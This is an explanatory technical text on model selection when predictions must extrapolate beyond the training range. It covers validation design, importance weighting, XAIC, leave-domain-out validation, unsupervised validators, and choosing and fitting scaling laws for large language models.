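Choosing with a few labelled out-of-range points may also improve accuracy only a little. *HAROOD* (2025) compares 16 training methods for recognizing activities from body sensors under out-of-range conditions, such as a new person or a new sensor position. Oracle selection, which chooses settings using the test labels, improved accuracy by only about 2 percentage points over in-range validation, and the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. A few labelled points would be unlikely to do better than the full set of test labels.

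### Dividing the data into four sets

An analyst with some out-of-range labels needs to keep four sets apart.

| Set | Where it comes from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | inside the range | fit every candidate |
| In-range validation | inside the range | discard candidates that fit badly |
| Out-of-range validation | outside the range | choose among the rest |
| Out-of-range test | outside the range, from different groups | measure the chosen model once |

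The out-of-range validation and test sets should not share groups. If the labels come from four new alloys with ten measurements each, two alloys should go into the validation set and two into the test set. Splitting each alloy's measurements between the sets would favour a model that happens to suit those four alloys.

It makes sense for the validation set to lie between the training data and the test set. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) does this in its tests with misleading clues, where the clue's strength in the validation data is between its strengths in the training and test data. Sahoo and colleagues did something similar with a network that learned how a cart with a swinging pole moves. They trained it on small random pushes and chose the model using stronger pushes. With one 20-second run for training and one for validation, the network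 could usually swing the pole upright, a position far outside its training data. They did not report how it would have done with in-range validation alone.

If labelling many examples is impractical, the analyst can choose which ones to label. Kay and colleagues' method picks the most informative examples based on where the candidate models agree and disagree. It identified a near-best classifier with fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and with fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time. Earlier methods often needed hundreds or thousands. Examples chosen this way are not a random sample, so a model's unweighted average error on them is not a fair estimate of its deployment error. The test set therefore still needs its own labels.

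### Why the winning score is too good

As with a reused suite of stress tests, the winner's score is partly luck, so the final test set is necessary. Suppose every candidate has a true out-of-range root mean square error of 0.50, with independent, normally distributed errors. The typical winning score with m candidates is the value that all m exceed with probability one half, so each candidate exceeds it with probability 0.5^(1/m). The chi-squared distribution then gives these median winning scores:

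| Candidates | 40 validation points | 400 validation points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

With 100 equally good candidates and 40 points, the candidate with the lowest measured error appears to have an error of 0.37, but its error on fresh data will be about 0.50. Choosing that candidate does no harm, since the others are no better, but relying on the 0.37 figure to decide whether the model is safe to use is harmful. The gap between measured and fresh-data error is smaller when candidates make similar errors on the same points, as successive versions from one training run often do.

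Each check against the out-of-range labels adds another chance that a model scores well by luck. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report oracle results, they therefore allow only 20 checks per training method, one for each combination of settings. They also train every model for the same number of steps, because choosing when to stop would add many more checks.

Choosing on the test data can also make a method look better than it is because the labels contain real information about the new conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the reported gains from special training methods on Colored MNIST disappeared when models were chosen without the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends testing on several new domains at once, because it is harder to find settings that happen to suit all of them.

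If there are too few labelled points for separate validation and test sets, the analyst can take turns using each point as the test. With five new alloys, the analyst chooses a model using four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each alloy has been the test case once. The average of the five test errors estimates how well the whole selection procedure works on a new alloy. The analyst can then use all five alloys to make the final choice, but should report this average rather than the chosen model's error on the alloys used to choose it.

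## How can a model be chosen when there are no labels from the new range?

Without labels from the new range, an analyst can choose between models only by assuming something about how the new conditions relate to the old ones. Methods differ mainly in this assumption, which may be about the inputs, the form of the true function, or how closely a new hospital or region resembles the known ones. Each method can fail badly when its assumption is wrong.

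### Weighting the validation data

Let p(x) be the density of inputs in training and q(x) their density in deployment. Suppose the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same, which is the usual covariate-shift assumption. If ℓ(x) is a model's expected loss at input x, its expected loss in deployment is

∫ q(x) ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × ℓ(x) dx.

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so ordinary validation data can estimate it:

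weighted error = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes importance weighting in cross-validation, where the weights multiply the losses on the held-out points.

In the earlier wheat example, 90% of the training fields were cool and 90% of the fields in the new district were hot, so each cool field gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 and each hot field gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. Model F's weighted error is then 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 9 × 0.4 = 0.37, which equals its error in the new district.

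The formula divides by p(x), so it works only if the training distribution covers every input that can occur in deployment. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this condition. In the sine example, the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the deployment inputs between 1 and 3, so q is zero at every validation point. All the weights are then zero, and every candidate has a weighted error of 0. If the analyst estimates the densities with smooth curves, the weights will not be exactly zero, but the largest will fall on the points nearest to x = 1. At those points x − x³/6 is still more accurate than 0.98 sin x, so weighting selects the wrong model.

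A partial gap is easier to miss. If 30% of the new fields are both hot and wet, and no training field is, the weighted error leaves out that 30%. The correct weights would then average 0.7 over the training data instead of 1. Some methods for estimating weights force the average to be 1, which hides the gap.

Even without a gap, a few points can have most of the total weight. Suppose the inputs are independent and normally distributed, and each mean shifts by one standard deviation. With one input, 1,000 weighted points are worth about 370 unweighted ones. With ten inputs, it takes about 22,000 weighted points to match a single unweighted one. Most validation sets also contain none of the rare points with very large weights, so their weighted error is too low, while the few sets that contain one give an error that is far too high. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk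 estimator on model selection* (2018) examines how this skew affects the choice of model.

One way to reduce the noise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no correction and 1 means the full correction. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best power depends on unknowns such as the severity of the shift. Another way is to use q/(αq + (1 − α)p) as the weight, which never exceeds 1/α. *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) adds a control variate, a correction based on a quantity whose true average is known, and reports that this selects better settings than plain weighting. None of these methods adds information about inputs that the training data do not cover.

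### Using the new inputs to set the penalty

Other methods use the unlabelled deployment inputs to work out how uncertain each model's predictions will be there. They build on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty for the number of fitted coefficients to the training error. Van Ommen (2014), in *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ*, points out that AIC's penalty is right only if the future inputs are the same as the training inputs. His replacement is called XAIC. For linear regression with a known noise variance σ², the two criteria are

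AIC = RSS/σ² + 2k

XAIC = RSS/σ² + k + κ, where κ = (n/n′) tr[X′ᵀX′(XᵀX)⁻¹].

RSS is the sum of squared training errors and k is the number of coefficients. X holds the n training inputs and X′ the n′ deployment inputs, with one column per coefficient. If the two sets of inputs are the same, κ equals k and XAIC equals AIC.

Suppose an analyst has many training inputs spread evenly over [0, 1] and wants a prediction at x = 2. The penalties for polynomials are then as follows.

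| Polynomial | AIC penalty | XAIC penalty at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 |
| Straight line | 4 | 30 |
| Quadratic | 6 | 876 |
| Cubic | 8 | 28,660 |

AIC selects the quadratic over the straight line if the quadratic lowers RSS/σ² by more than 2. XAIC requires a reduction of more than 846, because a small error in the quadratic coefficient barely changes predictions on [0, 1] but changes them a lot at x = 2. If the true function is curved, XAIC can still select the quadratic given enough data.

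Van Ommen also applied the criterion to one new input at a time, so that different inputs can get different models. He drew 100 noisy points from the function |x|, with most inputs between −2 and 2, and used the criterion to choose a polynomial of degree 0 to 6. The average degree was 5.6 for predictions at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 4. AIC, which doesn't take the new input into account, gave an average degree of 5.4. Far from the centre, the lower-degree polynomials chosen with the criterion had lower error than those chosen with AIC. In four further tests with six inputs and at most mild shifts, the differences were small, and this version of the criterion did slightly worse than AIC in two of them.

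The derivation assumes that each candidate family contains the true function and that the noise is the same in deployment. XAIC therefore penalizes uncertain coefficients but not a wrong formula. Neither x − x³/6 nor 0.98 sin x has fitted coefficients, so both penalties are zero. XAIC then wrongly chooses x − x³/6, which fits the training data better.

*Assessing Prediction Error at Interpolation and Extrapolation Points* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2018) extends the idea to correlated data, such as repeated measurements of the same patient. The method estimates the error at the new points by adding a correction to the training error. For ordinary regression with independent noise, the squared-error correction is σ²(k + κ)/n, which is van Ommen's penalty on a different scale. For correlated data, it also depends on how the new outcomes vary with the old ones. The usual form of the correction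 requires predictions that are unbiased at the new points, and the analyst has to know or estimate the covariances. A likelihood version, tAI, also assumes normally distributed data.

Rabinowicz and Rosset simulated patients measured at times 1 to 10 and predicted their outcomes at times 15 and 20. Choosing among three models by tAI gave a lower average error than choosing by either of two standard criteria, in all nine combinations of sample size and noise. The conditions were favourable, because one candidate was the true model and they supplied the true covariances. They also used real skull measurements of 27 children at ages 8, 10 and 12 to estimate the error at age 14. The standard criteria underestimated this error and tAI was generally closer, but this tested how well the criteria estimate error, not how well they choose a model.

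### Ruling out models with known facts

Sometimes the analyst knows something about the answer in the new range without having measured it. In the sine example, knowing that the quantity always stays between −1 and 1 is enough to reject x − x³/6, which predicts −1.5 at x = 3.

In *Toward Physically Plausible Data-Driven Models*, Kubalík, Derner and Babuška (2023) built this kind of knowledge into an equation-learning network. During training, the program keeps the best formula found so far. It switches to a new formula if the new one is simpler, or if it is equally simple and no worse on validation error and on every known constraint. Earlier rules for choosing a learned formula without out-of-range labels used only simplicity and validation error.

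One task was to learn the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel, r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂). The training data covered resistances up to 20 ohms, and the extrapolation test covered 20 to 40 ohms. The network received three facts: swapping the resistors doesn't change the result, two equal resistors give half the resistance of one, and the combined resistance never exceeds that of either resistor. The program can check these facts at any input without a label.

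Kubalík and colleagues compared this rule with one based on simplicity and error on 40 labelled out-of-range points. They also trained networks without the facts and chose among them using the same kind of labelled points. The table gives the median root mean square error outside the training range.

| Task | Facts in training, chosen without labels | Facts in training, chosen with 40 labels | No facts, chosen with 40 labels |
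|---|---|---|---|
| Resistors, 500 examples | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.702 |
| Resistors, 10 examples | 1.235 | 1.157 | 2.370 |
| Force of a magnet | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.246 |

When the network trained with the facts, choosing a model without labels worked about as well as choosing with them, and the differences in overall error were not statistically significant. Leaving the facts out of training did much more harm than leaving the labels out of selection, so most of the benefit came from better candidate models rather than a better selection rule.

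The magnet result is less impressive than it looks. The facts included the approximate force at each end of the new range, so the network effectively had two labelled points there. Only 16 of the 50 runs produced a formula with more than one active weight, so an analyst would need to run the program several times.

Known facts can rule out a formula but can't prove it right. The formula "half the smaller resistance" satisfies all three resistor facts, yet for 20 and 40 ohms it gives 10 ohms instead of 13.3. Validation error would expose this mistake, because the formula is also wrong inside the training range. A false "fact" is more dangerous, since it can rule out the correct model.

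### Leaving out whole domains

Data often come from several domains, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. An analyst who needs a model for a new hospital can use the known hospitals as stand-ins. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a model's settings for an unseen domain:

- **Pooled validation:** Hold out part of every training domain, combine these parts and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the new domain resembles the training domains.
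- **Leave one domain out:** For each combination of settings, train on all the known domains but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for every domain. Choose the settings with the best average accuracy, then retrain on all the known domains. This assumes that the new domain differs from the known ones much as they differ from each other.
- **Oracle selection:** Choose with labels from the new domain, as a yardstick for the other two rules.

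The study trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections to compare simple training, which minimizes the average error over all training examples, with eight specialized methods. Some of these methods made the network's internal features similar across domains, and one gave more weight to domains with high error. The table shows average accuracy in percent on the unseen domains.

| Selection rule | Simple training | Best specialized method |
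|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8 | 64.7 |
| Oracle selection | 68.9 | 69.4 |

No specialized method beat simple training by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Changing the selection rule changed simple training's score by up to five points.

Leaving out whole domains for validation did worse than pooled validation, although it seems closer to the real task. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, where the accuracy of simple training fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. Over the other six collections, the gap is only 0.8 points. Colored MNIST has three domains, so with one hidden for the final test and another left out for validation, each network trained on a single domain, which is a poor guide to how training on two would perform. The result is therefore weak evidence against leaving domains out when there are many.

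It also matters whether the left-out domain resembles the new one. Garcia and Naets improved extrapolation by holding out the edge of their data, but they knew that the new designs would lie beyond that edge. A model's error on left-out cartoons is a less direct guide to how it will handle sketches.

The *WILDS* benchmark uses separate domains for validation. Its ten datasets have realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, wildlife cameras and molecular scaffolds. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) ask developers to choose models on the out-of-distribution validation sets provided and to use the test sets only for the final evaluation. They warn that performance can vary a lot between domains, so it is easy to overfit to a test set with few domains. The tumour dataset, for example, has only one test hospital.

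WILDS includes only shifts that substantially reduced performance. Koh and colleagues left out several realistic shifts that did not, including changes of weather and location in object recognition for driving scenes. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing methods on hard shifts, but not for estimating how often a new domain causes such a drop.

Average validation accuracy can be the wrong basis for choosing a model that has to work for every group. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* cites evidence that choosing by average accuracy can give much worse results than choosing by worst-group accuracy. But to choose by worst-group accuracy, the analyst needs to know which group each validation example belongs to.

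Work from 2025 and 2026 has clarified the problem more than it has solved it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tunes every method on training-range data alone, as an analyst would have to, then measures whether the gains last as the shift grows. Such comparisons are not yet standard. For example, *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chooses its own model without deployment labels but compares it with published results for models that other researchers chose using those labels.

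*Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that in the worst case, when an adversary chooses the domains, labelled examples from the new domain barely reduce the amount of other data needed, unless there are enough of them to learn the task from the new domain alone. This is consistent with the success of Sahoo and colleagues with 40 labelled points. They only needed the points to pick out a good formula that the network had already found, and their task wasn't designed to be as hard as possible.

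### Scoring models on unlabelled data

An unsupervised validator scores each trained model without using labels from deployment. Many validators compute this score from the model's predictions on the new inputs. The simplest give higher scores for more confident predictions, but a classifier that puts every patient in the same class with complete confidence would then get a perfect score. Others therefore also give higher scores when the predictions vary across inputs. InfoMax, for example, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes.

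Rewarding varied predictions can also favor the worse model. Suppose 14% of the patients at a new hospital are ill. A model that diagnoses everyone correctly with full confidence has an InfoMax score of 0.58 bits. A model that calls a random half of the patients ill, also with full confidence, scores 1 bit, the maximum for two classes.

The largest medical test of these validators is the August 2026 study by Xiong and colleagues. They used ten methods of domain adaptation, which train a model on labelled images from one source and unlabelled images from another. The tasks were to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays and glaucoma in eye images. They trained more than 80,000 model versions and tested 13 validators on 11 changes of source. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen models, averaged over the 11 changes.

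| Way of choosing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 5 labelled brain scans, or 1% of the other images | 74.8 |
| Combined predictions of the models all the validators picked | 78.0 |
| Best validator for each change of source | 78.2 |
| 25 labelled brain scans, or 5% of the other images | 79.5 |
| Oracle selection | 84.5 |

The best validator was 6.4 points below oracle selection on average and 10.6 points below it in the worst case. An analyst would usually do worse, because the best validator varied with the change of source, and Xiong and colleagues needed the labels to identify it.

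Part of the gap may be luck. The oracle picked the best of more than a thousand versions on the same images used to measure its accuracy, and the brain-scan test sets had only about 100 scans. Luck is less likely to explain the largest gap, which came from a collection of 5,856 chest X-rays.

The same validator could be very good in one setting and misleading in another. On one pair of eye-image types, a validator that rewards confident and varied predictions had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.88 among versions trained by one method and −0.42 among versions trained by another. Choosing between training methods was harder. Error on labelled source images had a correlation of 0.57 with accuracy within one method, but −0.04 when the ten top-scoring versions of each method were pooled. Looking only at top-scoring versions lowers any correlation, but those are the versions an analyst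 has to choose between.

Importance weighting had mixed results in the study. In the brain-scan test described earlier, DEV-N, a refined form of importance weighting, was the best of the 13 validators. Plain importance-weighted cross-validation was not among the best eight, and unweighted error on the source images was only 1.3 points behind DEV-N.

Combining predictions avoids guessing which validator is best, but it can fail when the validators pick many poor models. For one pair of X-ray collections, the combined predictions were 55.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for the best validator. Over the other ten changes of source, the combination did better, with 80.3% compared with 78.5%.

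All the tasks in the study had two classes. Many of these validators need class probabilities, so they can't score a model that predicts a number, such as a temperature or a strength. An analyst with several labelled domains can test a validator before relying on it by hiding one domain's labels, using the validator to choose a model, and then checking the choice against those labels. The test is informative only if the hidden domain differs from the others in much the same way as the new one does.

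### What the analyst needs to know

Checking models against known facts about the new range is a good first step, because it takes little work and can rule out a model even if it fits the training data well. The choice among the other methods depends mainly on which of these things the analyst knows.

| Method | What the analyst needs to know |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | how common each kind of input is in training and deployment, that the training data cover all of them, and that inputs and outcomes are related in the same way |
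| XAIC and the estimators of Rabinowicz and Rosset | the new inputs or their distribution, the structure of the noise, and a family of formulas that contains the true function |
| Constraints | facts that are certain to hold in the new range |
| Leaving out domains | which domain each example comes from, and that the new domain differs from the known ones much as they differ from each other |
| Unsupervised validators | a sample of the new inputs, and evidence from similar tasks that the score follows accuracy |

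## How should one choose the formula that predicts large AI models from small ones?

Training a large language model costs too much for a developer to try several versions and keep the best. Developers instead train many smaller models and measure each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of held-out text. They then fit a formula, called a scaling law, to these losses and use it to predict the loss of the large model.

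Choosing a scaling law is a model selection problem in which the candidates are formulas and each training run is one data point. The training range covers the model sizes, amounts of data and compute used in the small runs, and the large run being predicted is always outside it.

The standard formula comes from a 2022 DeepMind study and is named after Chinchilla, a language model in that study:

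L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The analyst fits the five constants E, A, α, B and β. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, or FLOPs.

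For one set of runs described below, the fitted values were about E = 1.75, A = 500, α = 0.34, B = 710 and β = 0.31. With these values, the formula predicts a loss of 1.75 + 0.44 + 0.45 = 2.64 for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, which takes 100 times the compute, the predicted loss is 1.75 + 0.20 + 0.22 = 2.17.

### The best fit and the best forecast

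Early studies of scaling laws mostly reported the constants that best fitted the available runs. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued that researchers should judge these constants by how well they predict larger runs. In their main example, an image classifier's error rate followed a floor plus βx^c, where x is the number of training images it had seen. They fitted this formula to results for up to 500 million images.

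Five versions of the curve, with exponents c from about −0.24 to −0.40, nearly coincided on these results. The curve with exponent −0.24 fit them best, but the one with −0.40 gave the best predictions between 1 and 2 billion images. Ten times as many images leave 58% of the error above the floor with an exponent of −0.24, and 40% with −0.40. To match the same data, the −0.24 curve must have a lower floor, so it predicts more improvement from further data.

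Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared four formulas by fitting each to the lower half of a learning curve and testing it on the upper half. These tests went only to twice the fitted range, much less than most planners need.

### Three formulas on two sets of runs

The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for size and data, so extra data reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated from real runs how the benefit of data changes with model size. They found that increasing both together lowered the loss by more than separate terms allow. Their own formula, Skaling, adds one constant, k:

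L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

This is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1. On their two main sets of runs, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. They also tested Farseer, a 2025 formula with nine constants in which the effect of data depends on model size.

One set, published with the Farseer formula, has 404 runs with up to 6.4 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens. The other, SK-Grid, is their own and has 134 runs with up to 4.9 billion parameters. They held out random runs inside the fitted range, runs with larger models, runs with more data, and a few "far" runs beyond the range in both model size and data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true loss, with the standard deviation over five refits.

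| Runs and formula | Inside the range | Larger models | More data | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK-Grid: Chinchilla | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 1.44 ± 0.03 | 5.17 ± 0.28 |
| SK-Grid: Farseer | 1.66 ± 0.32 | 0.90 ± 0.49 | 4.45 ± 0.21 | 3.98 ± 1.25 |
| SK-Grid: Skaling | 0.33 ± 0.11 | 0.39 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.07 | 0.70 ± 0.39 |
| Farseer runs: Chinchilla | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 1.48 ± 0.03 | 1.98 ± 0.08 | 2.46 ± 0.19 |
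| Farseer runs: Farseer | 1.73 ± 0.45 | 2.37 ± 0.08 | 4.13 ± 1.36 | 2.43 ± 1.93 |
| Farseer runs: Skaling | 0.41 ± 0.05 | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 2.31 ± 0.18 |

Skaling did best in every column, so choosing by error inside the range would have had no selection regret. Without Skaling, an analyst using the same rule on SK-Grid to choose between the Farseer and Chinchilla formulas would have picked Chinchilla, which had half of Farseer's error inside the range but a higher error on the far runs. The regret would have been 1.19 percentage points.

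On the Farseer runs, the formula with the lowest in-range error was the right choice, but the choice hardly mattered. Errors inside the range differed by more than a factor of four, while errors far outside it were all between 2.3% and 2.5%.

There were only three far runs on SK-Grid and seven in the Farseer set. The standard deviations show how much the error changed when Videau and colleagues fitted the formulas to different subsets of the small runs, not how much it would change with different far runs. The reversal between Chinchilla and Farseer is therefore weak evidence about those formulas in general. Skaling also doesn't always help. It did about as well as Chinchilla on the original Chinchilla measurements and on a set of runs trained on code, and in both cases k was closer to 1.

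The choice of small runs can matter as much as the choice of formula. Videau and colleagues also fitted all three formulas to only the low-compute edges of each set, meaning small models trained for various lengths and models of various sizes trained briefly. On SK-Grid, these edges took about a fifth of the compute. Fitting to them alone raised Chinchilla's far error from 5.17% to 14.63%, but Skaling's only from 0.70% to 1.15%. On the Farseer runs, the edges took a tenth of the compute. Fitting to them raised Skaling's error inside the range from 0.41% to 0.85% but lowered its far error from 2.31% to 1.51%.

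A developer who has already fixed the number of tokens per parameter may not need a formula that includes both model size and data. In another test on the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues grouped runs by this ratio and, in each of 14 groups, held out the eight runs with the most compute. At ratios of 10 to 40, a simple power law in compute, fitted separately to each group, had an error of 0.77%, compared with 0.88% for Skaling and 3.47% for Chinchilla. Across all the ratios, Skaling had the lowest error, 0.60%.

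### The same loss but different advice

Developers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more data. Formulas with nearly equal errors can imply very different splits. On the Farseer runs, Chinchilla and Skaling had far errors of 2.46% and 2.31%, but at ten times the compute of those runs, their estimates of the best number of tokens per parameter differ by about a factor of ten.

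Videau and colleagues checked this by estimating the best ratio directly from how the loss changed between neighbouring runs. The ratio fell as compute (C) grew, in proportion to about C^−0.14. Skaling implies an exponent of −0.11, which is closer to this result than Chinchilla's +0.03. On SK-Grid, however, Skaling's fitted constants imply that the ratio should rise with compute, so the trend is not universal.

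It therefore makes sense to compare the models that the candidate formulas predict will be best, as well as the formulas' errors. If these models are similar, the choice of formula matters little. If they differ, a few extra small runs that vary the ratio at fixed compute would be more informative than further runs at the usual ratio.

### Random validation and high-compute validation

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, give a broader comparison of the two ways to choose. They wanted a formula that also works when data is scarce and a model sees the same examples many times. It keeps D for the number of different examples and adds T for the total number seen, counting repeats:

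L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ.

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the prediction never exceeds it. The last term of h represents overfitting, which grows with model size and shrinks with the number of different examples.

They compared this formula with five existing ones on nine sets of runs. Four sets were their own and covered handwritten digits, photographs, fluid flow and children's stories. The other five came from published studies of language models. They tested prediction inside the range with random five-fold cross-validation, and extrapolation by holding out the roughly 10% of runs with the most compute.

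The same formula won both tests on five of the nine sets. On a sixth, the Farseer runs, two formulas tied in cross-validation and one of them won on the high-compute runs. On the other three, different formulas won the two tests. The errors below are root mean square errors in the natural logarithm of the loss, so an error of 0.01 is about 1% of the loss. The Muennighoff formula, from 2023, extends the Chinchilla formula to repeated data.

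| Runs | Winner in cross-validation | Its high-compute error | Winner on high-compute runs | Its high-compute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories) | Bryant and Liu | 0.183 | Muennighoff | 0.079 |
| Chinchilla | Muennighoff | 0.019 | Bryant and Liu | 0.008 |
| Gadre (models trained on unusually many tokens) | Farseer | 0.037 | Bryant and Liu | 0.014 |

In all three cases, choosing by cross-validation more than doubled the error on the high-compute runs. To check whether this depended on a few small runs, Bryant and Liu resampled the training runs 200 times and refitted every formula. The formula that did best on the high-compute runs beat the one chosen by cross-validation in 94% of the resamples on TinyStories, 99% on the Chinchilla runs and 84% on the Gadre runs. Every resample was tested on the same high-compute runs, so these percentages don't show whether the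 result holds for other large runs.

Cross-validation was also unstable. On the Chinchilla runs, the error of Bryant and Liu's formula ranged from 0.005 to 0.090 across the five folds. The worst fold contributed almost two thirds of the formula's average error and was largely why the formula lost in cross-validation.

The best formula can also depend on which variable goes out of range. On the handwritten digits, Bryant and Liu's formula had an error of 0.127 on the high-compute runs, compared with 0.331 for the Chinchilla formula. When they held out the runs with the most distinct examples instead, the Chinchilla formula had a slightly lower error, 0.124 compared with 0.137.

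### The fitting procedure is part of the candidate

Two groups fitted the Farseer formula to the Farseer runs. Bryant and Liu's cross-validation error was about 0.3%, while Videau and colleagues report 1.73% inside the range. The tests were not identical, but the groups' errors for the Chinchilla formula were close, at about 0.9% and 0.77%. Bryant and Liu therefore probably found much better constants for the Farseer formula.

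Videau and colleagues say that the Farseer formula's nine constants may be harder to fit, and that several optimizers, including the original authors' own, gave no substantial improvement. This makes the reversal on SK-Grid less convincing, since the formula's high error inside the range there may reflect a poor fit. Any comparison of formulas also compares the procedures used to fit them, so each formula should get the same number of starting points and a check that its fit is close to the best possible.

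Another reason for caution is that the people who propose a new formula are usually the ones who test it. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) also reports that its own formula, UNSL, extrapolates best on 61% of the vision tasks and 89% of the language tasks tested. None of the three groups compares its formula with those of the other two.

Caballero and colleagues tested UNSL against three simplified versions of it, and UNSL predicted larger runs best on most tasks. The simplified versions can approximate the same curves if given enough constants, so UNSL extrapolated better because of rules built into the formula, such as how the loss approaches its floor when only one resource is limited.

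Formulas like UNSL can include any number of bends, so the analyst has to choose how many. Caballero and colleagues choose with an extrapolation split, in which no run in the training set may be larger in every dimension than a run in the validation set. They pick the number of bends that gives the lowest validation error, then refit on all the runs.

### Fits that agree on the small runs

Even after an analyst chooses a formula, very different constants may fit the small runs about equally well, which is another case of non-identifiability. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) created ten artificial runs spanning four powers of ten in compute, with 2% noise, and fitted L = E + A/C^α. Two sets of constants had fitting errors that differed by less than 0.12%, and both errors were within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two sets gave estimates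 of the compute needed to reach the same loss that differed by a factor of 74.6.

Small differences in predicted loss correspond to large differences in compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If the loss above the floor is proportional to C^−0.15, where C is compute, halving it takes about 100 times as much compute (2^(1/0.15)).

Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous, so it doesn't show what usually happens. They also examined four published sets of real runs, including those for Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. They fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way, by starting a local search from 3,125 combinations of constants and keeping the best result. Then they looked for other constants that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest run, these fits implied 14-fold to 146-fold differences in compute.

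Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting. The standard procedure's fitting errors were 2% to 180% above the lowest possible, and a better fit would have ruled out some of the alternatives. But the search for alternatives was not exhaustive, so the true spread for the same fitting error can only be wider.

### How a prediction envelope works

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the range of predictions from all nearly best fits, which they call a prediction envelope. The analyst finds the lowest fitting error, chooses a tolerance such as 1%, and looks for the highest and lowest predictions for the planned run among all constants whose fitting error is within that tolerance of the lowest.

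An ordinary search could miss the extremes, so they rewrite the formula in a form that makes a guarantee possible. For a formula in compute alone, it becomes

L = E + K × r^s, where s = ln(C/C_min), K = A/C_min^α and r = e^(−α).

C_min is the compute of the smallest run. For any run with at least that much compute, the prediction never falls when E, K or r increases. Suppose the algorithm considers a box of constants, with a lower and an upper limit for each. The three lower limits give the lowest prediction in the box, and the three upper limits give the highest. If a run's true loss lies outside the range between these predictions, every fit in the box has an error on that run at least as large as the gap between the true loss and the nearer prediction.

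The algorithm adds up these unavoidable errors and discards the box if the total is too large. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the check. To find the upper end of the envelope, it repeatedly examines the box with the highest possible prediction, and stops when every fit in that box is within the tolerance plus a small margin. Computing each end took under a minute for the artificial runs. For the Chinchilla formula, which has five constants, computing a guaranteed envelope at a similarly tight tolerance exceeded the available computing budget.

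An envelope covers uncertainty about the constants in a formula but not about the formula itself. In the artificial example, the envelope at 300 times the largest run goes from 0.120 to 0.239. The true curve has no floor and bends once, and its loss at that scale is about 0.045. Every nearly best fit predicts at least 2.6 times the true loss because the fitted formula can't represent the bend.

An envelope that allows only a 1% tolerance also leaves out most of the uncertainty due to noise, so the tolerance is not a confidence level. In ordinary least squares with ten data points and three constants, the usual 95% confidence region includes fits whose squared error is almost three times the minimum.

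### Ten times the compute and a thousand

A formula that predicts well at ten times the compute can still be badly wrong at a thousand. Here are two invented formulas, where x is compute divided by that of the largest small run:

- Formula 1: L = 1.800 + 0.500x^−0.15
- Formula 2: L = 1.675 + 0.625x^−0.13

| x | 0.001 | 0.03 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 | 3.21 | 2.65 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 1.98 |
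| Formula 2 | 3.21 | 2.66 | 2.30 | 2.14 | 1.93 |

A test run at x = 10 would hardly distinguish the two formulas, because their predictions differ by only 0.7%, compared with 2.4% at x = 1,000. Formula 2 predicts that reaching a loss of 1.98 takes about 270 times the compute of the largest small run, while formula 1 predicts 1,000 times. Around x = 10, their estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differ by a factor of only 1.3.

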